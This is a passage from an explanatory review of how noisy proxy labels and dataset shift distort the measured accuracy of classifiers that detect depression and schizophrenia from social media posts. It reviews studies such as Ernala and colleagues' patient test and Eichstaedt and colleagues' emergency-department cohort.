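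People who read the same posts can also disagree. In Harrigian and Dredze (2022), *Then and Now*, a doctoral student in computer science looked for evidence of depression in people's tweets, and two other readers checked some of the judgements. Agreement was 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa when the readers chose among four levels of evidence, and 0.50 when they chose among three. They differed in how readily they picked "uncertain" and how much weight they gave to displays of emotion as a sign of depression. The annotators of depressive tweets in the study by Farruque and colleagues did little better, though one was a practising clinician. Clinicians might still have agreed more often on the tweets in *Then and Now*. Some signs are also hard for a reader to notice, such as someone using "I" for 6% of their words instead of 5%.

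A person's claim to have been diagnosed can be true but out of date. "I was diagnosed with depression" could refer to a diagnosis made last week or to an illness that ended ten years ago.

### How random errors lower the AUC

Suppose a share α of the people labelled as cases do not have the condition, and a share β of those labelled as controls do. Let A be the AUC the classifier would have with correct labels. If the labelling errors are random, mislabelled people score like everyone else with the same true status.

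The AUC compares a random labelled case with a random labelled control. There are four possible pairs:

| The labelled case is really... | The labelled control is really... | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled case scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | Not depressed | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| Depressed | Depressed | (1 − α)β | 0.5 |
| Not depressed | Not depressed | α(1 − β) | 0.5 |
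| Not depressed | Depressed | αβ | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) gives an equivalent result for the errors that a training algorithm is designed to minimise.

For example, suppose that 30% of the labelled cases are not depressed, 8% of the labelled controls are depressed, and the true AUC is 0.80. The factor 1 − α − β is then 0.62, so the observed AUC is 0.5 + 0.62 × (0.80 − 0.5), or about 0.69. Even a perfect classifier would have an observed AUC of 0.81 on these labels.

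By the same formula, questionnaire errors could also lower the AUC measured in a participant sample. If semistructured interviews are correct and the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, a true AUC of 0.80 would appear as 0.71 in a sample where half the people are depressed, and as 0.61 in one where 10% are. The measured AUC depends on how common depression is only when the labels contain errors.

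The real loss is probably smaller because the errors are not fully random. Many people who score above the cut-off without meeting the interview criteria still have some symptoms, and they may write somewhat like people with depression.

### Why keyword labels can raise measured accuracy

Keyword searches tend to label healthy people as depressed when they write about depression, and to miss depressed people who don't. A classifier that detects writing about depression will therefore match the labels even when they are wrong.

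In this invented example, the labels have the same error rates as before, but the classifier flags 90% of the labelled cases and 10% of the labelled controls, whatever their true condition.

| Keyword label | True condition | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | Depressed | 700 | 630 |
| Depressed | Not depressed | 300 | 270 |
| Control | Depressed | 80 | 8 |
| Control | Not depressed | 920 | 92 |

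The classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity when measured against the keyword labels, which gives an AUC of 0.90. When measured against people's true condition, its sensitivity is 82% (638 of 780) and its specificity is 70% (858 of 1,220), which gives an AUC of 0.76. The label errors therefore make the classifier look better than it is, whereas random errors at the same rates would have lowered the measured AUC from 0.76 to 0.66.

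Kelley and colleagues compared keyword labels with questionnaire labels for depression, and their results suggest that the two do not disagree at random. If they did, even a perfect detector of depression as measured by the questionnaire would have had an AUC of only about 0.54 on the keyword labels, far below the 0.83 that the study's keyword classifier reached.

A classifier with enough data can still learn to rank people correctly when label errors depend on the text, under conditions set out in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016). Roughly, errors should be most common among borderline cases and become rarer as the evidence gets clearer in either direction. Disagreements over ambiguous posts might fit that pattern, but keyword errors often don't. A charity worker who tweets about depression services every day may be easy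 to recognise as a professional, yet a keyword search will almost certainly label that person as depressed.

*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, excluded studies that relied only on social media text, partly because of circular labels. The included studies had measured depression with interviews, questionnaires or clinical diagnoses. Across the 14 that supplied an AUC, the pooled value was 0.79 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.85). Much of the text came from interviews and answers to set questions, so this figure is a poor guide to how well a classifier could perform on ordinary posts.

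### How labels go out of date

The PHQ-9 covers symptoms from the past two weeks, but a participant's full posting history can cover years. Suppose a participant exports five years of posts, was depressed for six months in the second year, and feels well now. Their low score puts them in the control group, so the classifier is trained on the posts they wrote while depressed as examples of healthy writing.

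Researchers could avoid this by using only posts from around the time of the questionnaire, but they would lose most of the text. Someone who wrote 20,000 words over five years averaged only about 150 a fortnight, too few to measure pronoun use with any precision. Repeated questionnaires would help more, because each stretch of posts could have its own label.

Harrigian and Dredze studied how self-disclosure labels age. They took the CLPsych dataset, whose disclosures date from 2015 or earlier, and collected newer tweets up to 2021. They could get these for 444 of the 477 disclosers but only 172 of the 872 controls.

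They divided the tweets into three periods, with 250 tweets per person in each, and trained a classifier on each period. They tested the classifiers on people who were not in the training data. The labels for all three periods came from the original disclosures. Separately, the doctoral student read up to 30 tweets per person from a period, selected because theygave the largest increases in the classifier's depression score.

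| Period | AUC, trained and tested in the same period | Disclosers with some evidence of depression | Controls with some evidence of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 15 of 83 (18%) |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 2018–2021 | 0.68 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |

The share of disclosers who showed evidence of depression fell by about half, which is a good reason not to treat a disclosure from 2014 as a label for tweets from 2020. Those who no longer showed evidence may not have recovered, because the reader saw only a few tweets and people can stop writing about an illness they still have. The reader also found strong evidence of depression in about 4% of the controls in the first period, so a comparison group of random accounts can include people with depression.

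The AUC fell much less than the evidence did. The label-noise formula would predict a fall from 0.71 to about 0.60 by the last period if the reader's judgements were right, the other errors were random and the classifier's true accuracy had stayed the same. The actual AUC was 0.68. Harrigian and Dredze suggest that the reader may have missed some evidence, or that the classifier was partly detecting something more lasting than depression. They noticed that disclosers often wrote openly about subjects such as sex, drug use and family conflict, a habit that can continue long after an episode of depression ends.

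Newer tweets didn't make better training data. A classifier trained on tweets from 2012–2015 had an AUC of 0.69 on tweets from 2018–2021, and one trained on tweets from the later period had 0.68. Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording the date of each diagnosis so researchers can choose posts from a period when the label is likely to be true.

### Emergency patients labelled by medical record

Eichstaedt and colleagues used dated diagnoses from medical records rather than from the posts. Over 26 months, they approached 11,224 patients in an urban emergency department in the United States. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social media data, and the researchers retrieved Facebook data from 1,175. The records covered visits across the health system, not just the emergency department.

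Of the 1,175 patients, 176 (15.0%) had a diagnosis code for depression in their records. The researchers wanted to predict the diagnosis before it was first recorded, so they used only earlier posts. That left 114 patients with at least 500 words of posts. Another 49 had written nothing on Facebook before their first recorded diagnosis.

For each of the 114 patients with recorded depression, the researchers randomly chose five controls who had no recorded depression and had written at least 500 words before that patient's cut-off date. They chose this ratio to approximate the rate of depression in the wider population. After they removed one patient with too little text, the sample had 683 people, of whom 16.7% were cases. Using the same cut-off date for each case and its controls kept differences between years, such as changes in slang, from being mistaken for symptoms.

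The classifier used words, two-word phrases and 200 topics that an algorithm had found in the posts. In ten-fold cross-validation, with each patient and the matching controls kept in the same fold, its AUC was 0.69. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.75. Age, sex and race alone gave an AUC of 0.57, and the length and frequency of posts gave 0.59. With equal numbers of cases and controls, the classifier's AUC was 0.68.

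Posts written closer to the diagnosis seemed more informative. Among 307 patients who had posted in each of seven time windows, the AUC was 0.72 for the six months before the diagnosis and 0.62 for the period from nine to three months before it. Only 56 of these patients were cases, so both figures are imprecise, but the difference fits the idea that a label is most accurate for posts written near the time of diagnosis.

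The control group is the weakest part of the design because it includes anyone without a recorded diagnosis, and Eichstaedt and colleagues themselves describe depression as underdiagnosed. If 10% of the controls had unrecognised depression and wrote like the diagnosed patients, the true AUC would be about 0.71 instead of the reported 0.69. If, in addition, 20% of the diagnosed patients were wrongly labelled, it would be about 0.77. Some apparent false alarms would then be people with unrecognised depression, whom screening is meant to find.

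Errors in the diagnosis labels may not be random. Someone who hides depression from doctors may also hide it on Facebook, and would then count as a correctly classified control, making the measured AUC too high. People who see doctors more often also have more chances to be diagnosed. The topic most strongly associated with a later diagnosis contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues connect this with evidence that people with depression visit emergency departments more often, but the association could also reflect who gets diagnosed.

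To clean up the control group, the researchers excluded 40 people with related diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, and 36 who had been prescribed antidepressants without a depression code. This probably removed some hidden cases of depression, but it also removed people who are hard to tell apart from depressed patients and whom a hospital using the classifier would still have to score.

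Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that their classifier roughly matches screening questionnaires. They compared it with results from a study of 1,551 older adults, which checked questionnaires against diagnoses in insurance claims. This comparison suggests that Facebook posts and questionnaires agree with medical records about equally well, but it can't show that they would agree equally well with interviews. In the studies Negeri and colleagues pooled that used semistructured interviews, the PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.90.

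### When better labels outweigh more people

If label errors are random, a large sample can make up for them in training. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that, for certain training methods, the upper limit on the error caused by limited data is proportional to 1/(1 − α − β). This error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a team needs about 1/(1 − α − β)² times as many people to compensate. With 30% of cases (α) and 8% of controls (β) mislabelled, it needs about 260 people for every 100 it would need with perfect labels.

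Labels in participant samples also contain errors. If half the people in a sample are depressed and its labels come from the PHQ-9, only about 130 people with the noisier social media labels would be needed to match 100 participants. A collection of 5,000 disclosers and controls would be much more useful than those 100 participants, provided its label errors were random.

If the label errors depend on the text, collecting more accounts with the same search doesn't help. A few hundred assessed participants may then be more useful for training, if they are enough for the classifier to learn anything reliable.

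Good labels matter even more for testing. In the invented keyword example, a test on all 2,000 accounts would give an AUC of 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.89 to 0.91, although the true value is 0.76. A test on 100 correctly labelled people from the same population, half of them depressed, would typically give an interval of 0.68 to 0.84, which excludes 0.90. With 30 people, the interval would be about 0.61 to 0.91, too wide to rule out 0.90.

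If those 100 people had PHQ-9 labels instead of correct ones, random labeling errors would lower the expected AUC from 0.76 to about 0.68. A low AUC in a participant sample can therefore come from the questionnaire as well as the classifier. Interviewing even some of the participants would help researchers tell which one caused it.

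## Keyword-trained classifiers tested on patients

Very few studies have trained a classifier on proxy labels and then tested it on people diagnosed by clinicians. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) did this for schizophrenia. It trained three classifiers on Twitter users with proxy labels and a fourth on patients, then tested all four on the same patients and healthy volunteers. The three Twitter classifiers did no better than chance. However, the test had only 29 people, and nearly all the patient study's posts came from Facebook rather than Twitter, so the reason for the failure is uncertain.

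### Four training sets and one test

Each Twitter classifier used a kind of label that earlier studies had relied on.

- **Followers:** 861 users who followed the Schizophrenia and Related Disorders Alliance of America, a support organisation. The researchers treated every follower as a person with schizophrenia.
- **Disclosers:** 412 users who had stated on Twitter in 2014 that they had schizophrenia. The researchers removed unsuitable examples by hand.
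- **Checked disclosers:** 153 users whose disclosures two psychiatrists had judged genuine, out of 635 they examined. For each user, the psychiatrists read the disclosure and the ten posts on either side of it.

The controls for these groups came from a random stream of tweets. Ernala and colleagues excluded anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia, then matched the rest to the cases on language and number of posts, followers and followed accounts.

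For the patient classifier, the researchers recruited 88 people aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments. All had schizophrenia or a similar psychotic disorder, according to clinical scales and a structured interview. The 55 controls were healthy volunteers whom earlier studies had screened for psychiatric disorders. Participants provided their full Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained the classifier on 68 patients and 46 controls, and used the other 20 patients and 9 controls to test all four classifiers.

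Every classifier started from the same 550 features, made up of the 500 most frequent words and short phrases and 50 LIWC categories.

### Results on the 29 test participants

The cross-validation column shows how well each classifier predicted the kind of label it was trained on. The other columns use the clinical diagnoses. The intervals come from the Hanley–McNeil formula, and the counts come from the published error rates.

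| Training cases | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the patient test | 95% interval | Patients flagged (of 20) | Controls flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.39 | 2 | 5 |
| Disclosers | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.61 | 12 | 7 |
| Checked disclosers | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.74 | 15 | 8 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 14 | 1 |

(The article's error chart for the patient classifier has the two groups' labels swapped. The counts in the last row follow its reported precision and recall.)

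A team choosing among the four classifiers by cross-validation would have picked the follower classifier, which performed worst on patients, over the patient classifier, which performed best.

All three Twitter classifiers did much worse on patients than in cross-validation, and this main result holds despite the wide intervals. Even the checked-discloser classifier, whose performance fell least, had a cross-validation interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.90, entirely above its interval on patients.

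The patient classifier's AUC is 0.31 higher than the checked-discloser classifier's, and the interval for that difference (0.03 to 0.59) only just excludes zero. The intervals for its advantage over the discloser classifier (0.16 to 0.72) and the follower classifier (0.37 to 0.87) are further from zero. All three intervals are approximate. They assume that the errors in the AUCs are unrelated, but the classifiers all scored the same 29 people, so their errors are probably related.

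The test can't establish Ernala and colleagues' further conclusion that having clinicians check disclosures improves a classifier. The checked-discloser classifier's AUC was 0.13 higher than the discloser classifier's, but the interval for the difference (−0.20 to 0.46) includes zero. Its accuracy was also higher (55% against 48%), but it flagged 23 of the 29 people instead of 19, and flagging more people tends to raise accuracy when most of them are patients. Flagging everyone would have given an accuracy of 69% and an F1 of 0.82, slightly above the patient classifier's F1 of 0.80.

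### How a classifier can do worse than chance

Pairing each of the 20 patients with each of the 9 controls gives 180 pairs. An AUC of 0.20 means that the follower classifier gave the control the higher score in about 144 of them, compared with about 90 expected from guessing. Its scores therefore separated the two groups, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would have produced an AUC of 0.80, nearly as good as the patient classifier's.

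This can happen when a feature points towards schizophrenia in the training data and away from it among patients. A feature with a positive weight pushes the score towards schizophrenia, and one with a negative weight pushes it towards the controls. Some of the published weights have opposite signs:

| Feature | Follower classifier | Checked-discloser classifier | Patient classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
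| "I'm" | −0.825 | 0.44 | 0.002 |
| "help" | 1.632 | 0.401 | 0.0002 |
| Words about the body | 0.729 | 0.52 | −0.002 |
| Words about social life | 1.109 | Not listed | −0.002 |
| Verbs | Not listed | 0.58 | −0.002 |

Only the signs of the weights are comparable between columns, because their sizes depend on how the researchers scaled the features and fitted the model. The follower classifier's signs are opposite to the patient classifier's on three of the four features they share in this table. The checked-discloser classifier's signs match the patient classifier's on "I'm" and "help" but differ on the body and verbs. That mix of matching and opposite signs could leave its performance near chance.

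Swearing is a clearer case. The follower classifier gave three common swear words weights between −0.63 and −0.94, and it missed a patient who used them often. A schizophrenia charity's followers are likely to include clinicians, carers and other charities, who may swear less than random Twitter users do. Patients, however, seem to swear more than other people. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) found that people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders swore more in their Facebook messages than healthy volunteers did.

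The false alarms fit the same explanation. The follower classifier flagged a healthy volunteer who had written about taking a "mental screenshot of notes" and joked about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. "Mental" and "illness" were among its strongest signs of schizophrenia. The checked-discloser classifier flagged another volunteer who often used "creepy", "hell", "jesus" and "help" in casual conversation or when discussing pop culture. It also missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

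### Facebook archives and public tweets

The patient data differed from the Twitter data in platform and audience as well as in labels. About 99% of the patient study's posts came from Facebook, and most of the patients had private accounts, whereas the Twitter classifiers were trained only on public tweets. Some of the classifiers' failure may therefore come from the change of platform or audience, and would have occurred even if every follower and discloser had schizophrenia.

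Patients and controls also differed in platform. Facebook data came from 73 of the 88 patients (83%) but only 32 of the 55 controls (58%), and the rest gave Twitter data. A classifier that used only the platform, scoring every Twitter archive above every Facebook archive, would have an AUC of 0.38 on the full sample, the same as the discloser classifier's result. The reverse scoring would give an AUC of 0.62, so the patient classifier could also have gained something from the platform. Ernala and colleagues do not report how many of the 29 test participants gave each kind of data.

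The posting histories also differed greatly in length. The median was about 28,600 posts for patients, 1,376 for the checked disclosers and 320 for the followers. Patients had posted more than their controls, whose median was 21,200, while followers had posted less than theirs, whose median was 1,113. If any of the features reflected how much a person had written, the follower classifier would have learned that association in the wrong direction for patients, too.

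None of these changes applied to the patient classifier. Its test participants were recruited in the same way as its training cases, and their data had the same mix of platforms on average. Its 0.82 is therefore an internal validation result, while the other three results are external. The 0.82 doesn't show how the classifier would perform at another hospital or on Twitter disclosers. Ernala and colleagues did not test it on the disclosers.

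Testing the Twitter classifiers on the patient study's Twitter data could have separated some of these explanations. The classifiers were not trained on any of the study's participants, so the researchers could have scored them on all 38 who gave Twitter data (15 patients and 23 controls). This would have removed the change of platform and, with more controls, been slightly more precise than the test on 29 people. An AUC near 0.5 would then have been much stronger evidence against the proxy labels.

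Ernala and colleagues defended combining Facebook and Twitter data by comparing word vectors, as Saha and colleagues had done. The cosine similarity between text from the two platforms was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls, and they judged the platforms linguistically equivalent. They later used similar measurements to compare each Twitter group with the patients, and presented the followers' similarity of 0.907 as evidence of dataset shift. These interpretations are inconsistent, because 0.907 is a higher similarity than the 0.84 they had accepted as equivalence.

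The disclosers and checked disclosers had cosine similarities of 0.980 and 0.982 to the patients, yet classifiers trained on these two groups failed on the patients. Cosine similarity between whole collections of text is therefore a poor predictor of whether a classifier will work on both.

### What the Twitter classifiers learned

Ernala and colleagues argue that the Twitter classifiers learned how people write when they talk openly about schizophrenia or look for support, and that the patients they studied did little of either on social media. This is convincing for the follower classifier, whose strongest features included "mental health", "illness", "stigma" and "mhchat", a hashtag for mental-health discussions. These terms were rare in the patients' posts.

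In an earlier study, *Quantifying the Language of Schizophrenia in Social Media*, Mitchell, Hollingshead and Coppersmith (2015) similarly noticed that many disclosers seemed to be discussing a recent diagnosis or fighting stigma. They separated 174 disclosers from controls of similar estimated age and gender with 82.3% accuracy.

The case is weaker for the two classifiers trained on disclosers. Many of the checked-discloser classifier's top features, such as "alone", "cry", "hard" and "feeling", could reflect either distress or a willingness to write about it. Some of these words might be useful signs of illness on Twitter but appear less often on Facebook, where relatives are reading.

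The patient classifier is also an unreliable standard for judging the others. Its top features included "angel", "burning", "lifetime" and "attack". The training set had only 114 people, so a few prolific writers could account for words like these. A feature's absence from this list is therefore weak evidence that it is unrelated to schizophrenia.

### What clinicians can judge from a disclosure

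The procedure for checking disclosures came from Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues' *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia* (2017). They searched Twitter for phrases such as "I am schizophrenic" and "my schizophrenia" and found 15,504 users. A psychiatrist and another mental-health clinician then examined a random sample of 671 users.

| Clinicians' judgement of the disclosure | Users |
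|---|---|
| Genuine | 146 (22%) |
| Uncertain | 101 (15%) |
| Not genuine | 424 (63%) |

The rejected tweets included jokes, a news headline about a prisoner and a student's remark about an article on schizophrenia. Jagfeld and colleagues' search for bipolar disclosures on Reddit returned a far smaller share of false matches, probably because it used stricter phrases. A team that doesn't check the results of a loose search could train on a "schizophrenia" group consisting mostly of people who were joking or quoting someone else.

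The clinicians agreed well on which disclosures were genuine, with a kappa of 0.81. That is much higher than the agreement on depression in tweets described earlier, but the task was easier because they were deciding whether a person meant what they wrote. They had no medical histories to check the disclosures against, and someone can sincerely report a wrong diagnosis or have psychotic symptoms caused by another condition, such as severe depression.

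Birnbaum and colleagues trained a classifier on the 146 genuine disclosers and 146 random users who had never mentioned schizophrenia or psychosis. In cross-validation, its average AUC was 0.88. They then gave 100 new users to both the classifier and the clinicians:

| | Clinicians: genuine | Clinicians: not genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 14 | 37 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 45 |

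Clinicians judged only 27% of the flagged users to be genuine disclosers. One user flagged by mistake had written that their parents were convinced they had schizophrenia. Examples like this suggest that the new users also came from a search for disclosures. The classifier had learned to distinguish genuine disclosers from random accounts, not from people who mention schizophrenia for other reasons.

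### Recommendations and how researchers responded

Ernala and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to inform clinical decisions must train their classifiers on patient data. They recommend partnerships between computer scientists, clinicians and patients, and secure shared systems for collecting data. They also point to data donation projects such as OurDataHelps, which gathers social media histories for suicide prevention research.

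They also see a role for proxy signals, which researchers could use to find and recruit people for clinical studies. Interviewing each discloser who agreed to take part would directly address the label problem by showing how often the disclosures match a diagnosis. They acknowledge that their suggestion to combine several proxy signals is more speculative.

They also suggest importance weighting, in which training cases that resemble the test population count for more. If frequent swearers made up 2% of followers but 20% of patients, each swearing follower would count ten times. This can correct for having too few people of a certain kind, but not for wrong labels. If most of those swearing followers were relatives of patients, their wrong labels would also count ten times.

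De Choudhury, the last-named author of the 2019 article, repeats its result in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) and again calls for clinically annotated datasets that people donate. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) cites the result in recommending interviews or validated questionnaires over forum membership and disclosures. However, *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) still describes a Reddit dataset built from disclosures as distinguishing "clinical cases" from passing sadness, though it acknowledges that self-reported diagnoses are uncertain.

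### Later results from clinics

The same hospital group continued to recruit patients. In an early report, *Identifying Psychotic Symptoms and Predicting Relapse Through Social Media*, Birnbaum, Rizvi and colleagues (2018) reported 80% accuracy in separating 62 people with psychotic disorders from 24 healthy controls. Classifying all 86 participants as having a psychotic disorder would have been 72% accurate.

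The 2020 study by Birnbaum and colleagues was larger and used only Facebook data, avoiding a mix of platforms. Its 223 participants were 79 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, 74 with mood disorders and 70 healthy volunteers. Diagnoses came from medical records. The researchers analysed private messages and photos from the 18 months before each patient's first psychiatric hospitalisation, so hospital treatment could not have affected what they wrote. They used nested cross-validation and kept each participant's data together in the splits.

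| Comparison | AUC | 95% interval (Hanley–McNeil) |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia spectrum and healthy volunteers | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Schizophrenia spectrum and mood disorders | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.80 |

The first result matches the patient classifier's cross-validation AUC in the 2019 study. The two studies recruited through the same hospital at about the same time and may share participants, so the first result isn't an independent replication.

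The groups also differed in ways unrelated to illness. Men made up 67% of the schizophrenia group and 29% of the healthy volunteers, so a rule that flagged every man would have had an AUC of 0.69. A text classifier could pick up some of that difference from how men and women write. Birnbaum and colleagues found no association between sex and language within either group, which argues against this explanation, but the groups were small enough that the study could have missed an association.

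*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* addresses the demographic problem more directly. It used Facebook posts from 999 consenting patients and labels from their medical records. Adding the language of the posts to demographic information improved predictions for 18 of 21 disease categories, and psychoses were among the conditions where it helped most.

The 2020 study also examined 22 people whom its three-way classifier misclassified at least 80% of the time. Eight had schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, but the classifier labeled them as having mood disorders. The treatment team had recorded significant mood symptoms for seven of those eight, so some of the errors may reflect overlap between the two diagnoses.

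These clinic studies trained and tested their classifiers on participants. They show that patients' archives contain some information about diagnosis, but they did not test a classifier trained on followers or disclosers.

### Other conditions and newer language models

In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) trained a classifier to separate Reddit posts in anxiety forums from those in general forums. It had an AUC of 0.95 on posts by new authors from the same forums. Utsa then compared 17 interviewed people who had high scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, with 18 who had low scores. Nine of 12 classifier features differed between these two groups in the same direction as they did between the anxiety and general forums.

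Utsa treats this as evidence that the features generalise, but it is much weaker evidence than a test of the classifier would be. If each feature had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, nine or more would agree about 7% of the time, and several of these features measure nearly the same thing, which makes a coincidence more likely. The three that disagreed could also make the classifier perform much worse if they had large weights, as the follower classifier's results show. The interviews were spoken, and their labels measured depression, not anxiety.

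Studies that pair people's own posts with their depression questionnaire scores have found only modest accuracy. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.39 for Facebook posts and text messages, and an AUC of 0.63 for Instagram.

Schizophrenia classifiers still often score highly when posts are labelled by the forum they came from. The review *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders* describes a 2021 study that separated posts in Reddit's schizophrenia forum from posts in forums on topics such as fitness and jokes, with an AUC of 0.97. The study had no evidence that the schizophrenia forum's users had a diagnosis.

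Miranda e Silva, Rodrigues and Vital Brazil (2026), in *On the interface between linguistics, computer science and psychiatry*, made the task harder by removing nearly all mental-health forums and taking the controls' posts from the same forums as those of 183 people who said they had schizophrenia. Their BERT-based classifier, which they did not test on patients, had an AUC of 0.78 on held-out posts. It still relied partly on words related to schizophrenia, and the AUC could be too high if posts by the same person appeared in both the training and test sets.

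A newer model can also do well in internal validation and then fail on other data. In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), a classifier trained only on sentences that expressed symptoms had an F1 of about 0.9 on similar sentences. When the researchers applied it to tweets by people who had disclosed autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, it assigned symptoms of depression to banter about sport with high confidence. An added language-model filter raised precision several-fold, but language models had also supplied the reference labels for tuning it.

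## Accuracy when a classifier moves to another dataset

The patient test in the previous section changed the platform, the audience, the people and the labels at once, so it can't show which change lowered accuracy the most. Other researchers have changed fewer things at a time, for example by moving a classifier between two Reddit datasets, or from people's Facebook posts to the same people's text messages. Accuracy usually fell, by anywhere from almost nothing to most of the classifier's advantage over chance.

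### Three kinds of dataset shift

Call an account's features x and its owner's condition y. The probability of finding a particular combination of the two in a dataset factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

Dataset shift can affect different parts of this equation.

- Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the way people write, while P(y | x) stays the same. A classifier trained on students will meet fewer posts about exams and more about children when a team applies it to older adults. But two people with the same features are equally likely to be depressed, whichever group they come from.
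- Prior shift is a change in P(y), the prevalence of the condition, while P(x | y) stays the same. A team might train on equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, then score a population in which 10% are depressed.
- Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between text and condition. "Can't sleep" usually describes insomnia in a depression forum, but among fans of a band that has just announced a tour, it mostly describes excitement.

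A move from a participant sample to a keyword-collected one is likely to involve all three.

### Corrections that need no new labels

Prior shift is the easiest to correct if researchers know roughly how common the condition is in the new group. They convert each score to odds and rescale it:

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

Here π₁ is the share of cases in the training data and π₂ the share in the new group. If these are 50% and 10%, a score of 0.64 becomes 0.16. The ranking of people stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change, but far fewer people exceed a threshold of 0.5. The correction assumes the original scores were accurate probabilities.

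For covariate shift, researchers can use importance weighting, which the patient study recommended. Each training account counts in proportion to how much more common its features are in the new group:

w(x) = P(x in the new group) / P(x in the training data)

Nobody knows these probabilities for a long list of features, so researchers usually estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the groups are the same size and this classifier gives a training account an 80% chance of belonging to the new group, the account's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The method requires posts from the new group but no diagnoses.

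Weighting greatly reduces the effective sample size when the groups differ a lot. Suppose 10 of 100 participants are over 40, compared with 90% of the new group. The 10 older participants each get a weight of 9, and the 90 younger ones a weight of 1/9. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is then about 12 instead of 100. If the study had recruited nobody over 40, weighting could not correct for their absence.

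A keyword search selects accounts by their text alone, so in principle it can produce pure covariate shift, but only if the classifier uses all the text that the search used. If researchers delete the search words or reduce a posting history to a few dozen word categories, a charity worker and a patient can look identical to the classifier, even though the search may find many more of one than of the other. Recruitment may also cause more than covariate shift, because participants choose whether to join a study and their condition may affect that choice directly.

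Another correction adjusts word frequencies. *Studying Depression Using Linguistic Features from Multiple Social Media Sources* (Seth, 2018) describes how Rieman and colleagues adapted a personality model from Facebook to Twitter. They rescaled overrepresented words by the ratio of their average frequency on Facebook to that on Twitter. A word twice as common on Twitter would count half as much there. The correlation between education and estimated openness, a personality trait, rose from 0.32 to 0.55.

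This correction treats every difference in average word use as an effect of the platform. That could be reasonable for two broad groups of users. But if one group consists of people who have disclosed depression, they may use more sadness words because more of them are sad, and rescaling would remove part of the signal the classifier is meant to detect.

None of these methods can correct concept shift. Suppose that a third of the people in each of two groups often write that they are exhausted. In one group most of these people are depressed, and in the other most have newborn babies. If their posts are otherwise similar, no calculation on the posts can reveal the difference, so researchers have to assess some people in the new group.

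### From one platform to another

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression classifiers on one platform's data and tested them on another's. They found a "substantial loss" in accuracy, as well as confounding factors that can make a classifier look better than it is.

The project's code repository, *emnlp 2020 mental health generalization*, lists five datasets that the researchers used or planned to use. Two come from Twitter (CLPsych 2015 and Multitask) and three from Reddit (SMHD, a dataset by Wolohan and colleagues, and RSDD, with about 9,000 users who disclosed a diagnosis). The depressed users in the Wolohan dataset had posted in a depression forum, while those in the other four had disclosed a diagnosis. The tests therefore measure how well classifiers trained on one set of proxy labels predict another.

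*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) reports that the factors Harrigian and colleagues examined included sample size, the balance of cases and controls, timing and self-disclosure. Timing can mislead a classifier if the cases' posts come from 2013 to 2015 and the controls' from 2016. Mentions of "Pokémon Go", a game released in July 2016, would then strongly predict that someone was a control. Cross-validation wouldn't expose the problem, but the term would be useless as a predictor in a dataset where both groups posted in the same years.

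Similarly, if the cases come from a depression forum and the controls from a general question-and-answer forum, a classifier can learn to recognise each forum's topics and habits. Researchers can discard posts to match the two groups on dates and forums, but this does not remove the effect of self-disclosure. If people who self-disclose on both platforms write openly about themselves, a classifier that has learned this habit could do well on both. Good transfer between two self-disclosure datasets is therefore weak evidence that the classifier detects depression.

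In *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that three datasets, all from Reddit, differ in which forums they include, how many years of posts they cover and how their makers identified depressed users. They add that accuracy still tends to fall significantly when researchers try to adapt a classifier from one to another. The choice of dataset matters for the whole field because most of the 310 papers that Bucur and colleagues reviewed used data from one of three sources: the LT-EDI workshop, the eRisk competitions or CLPsych 2015.

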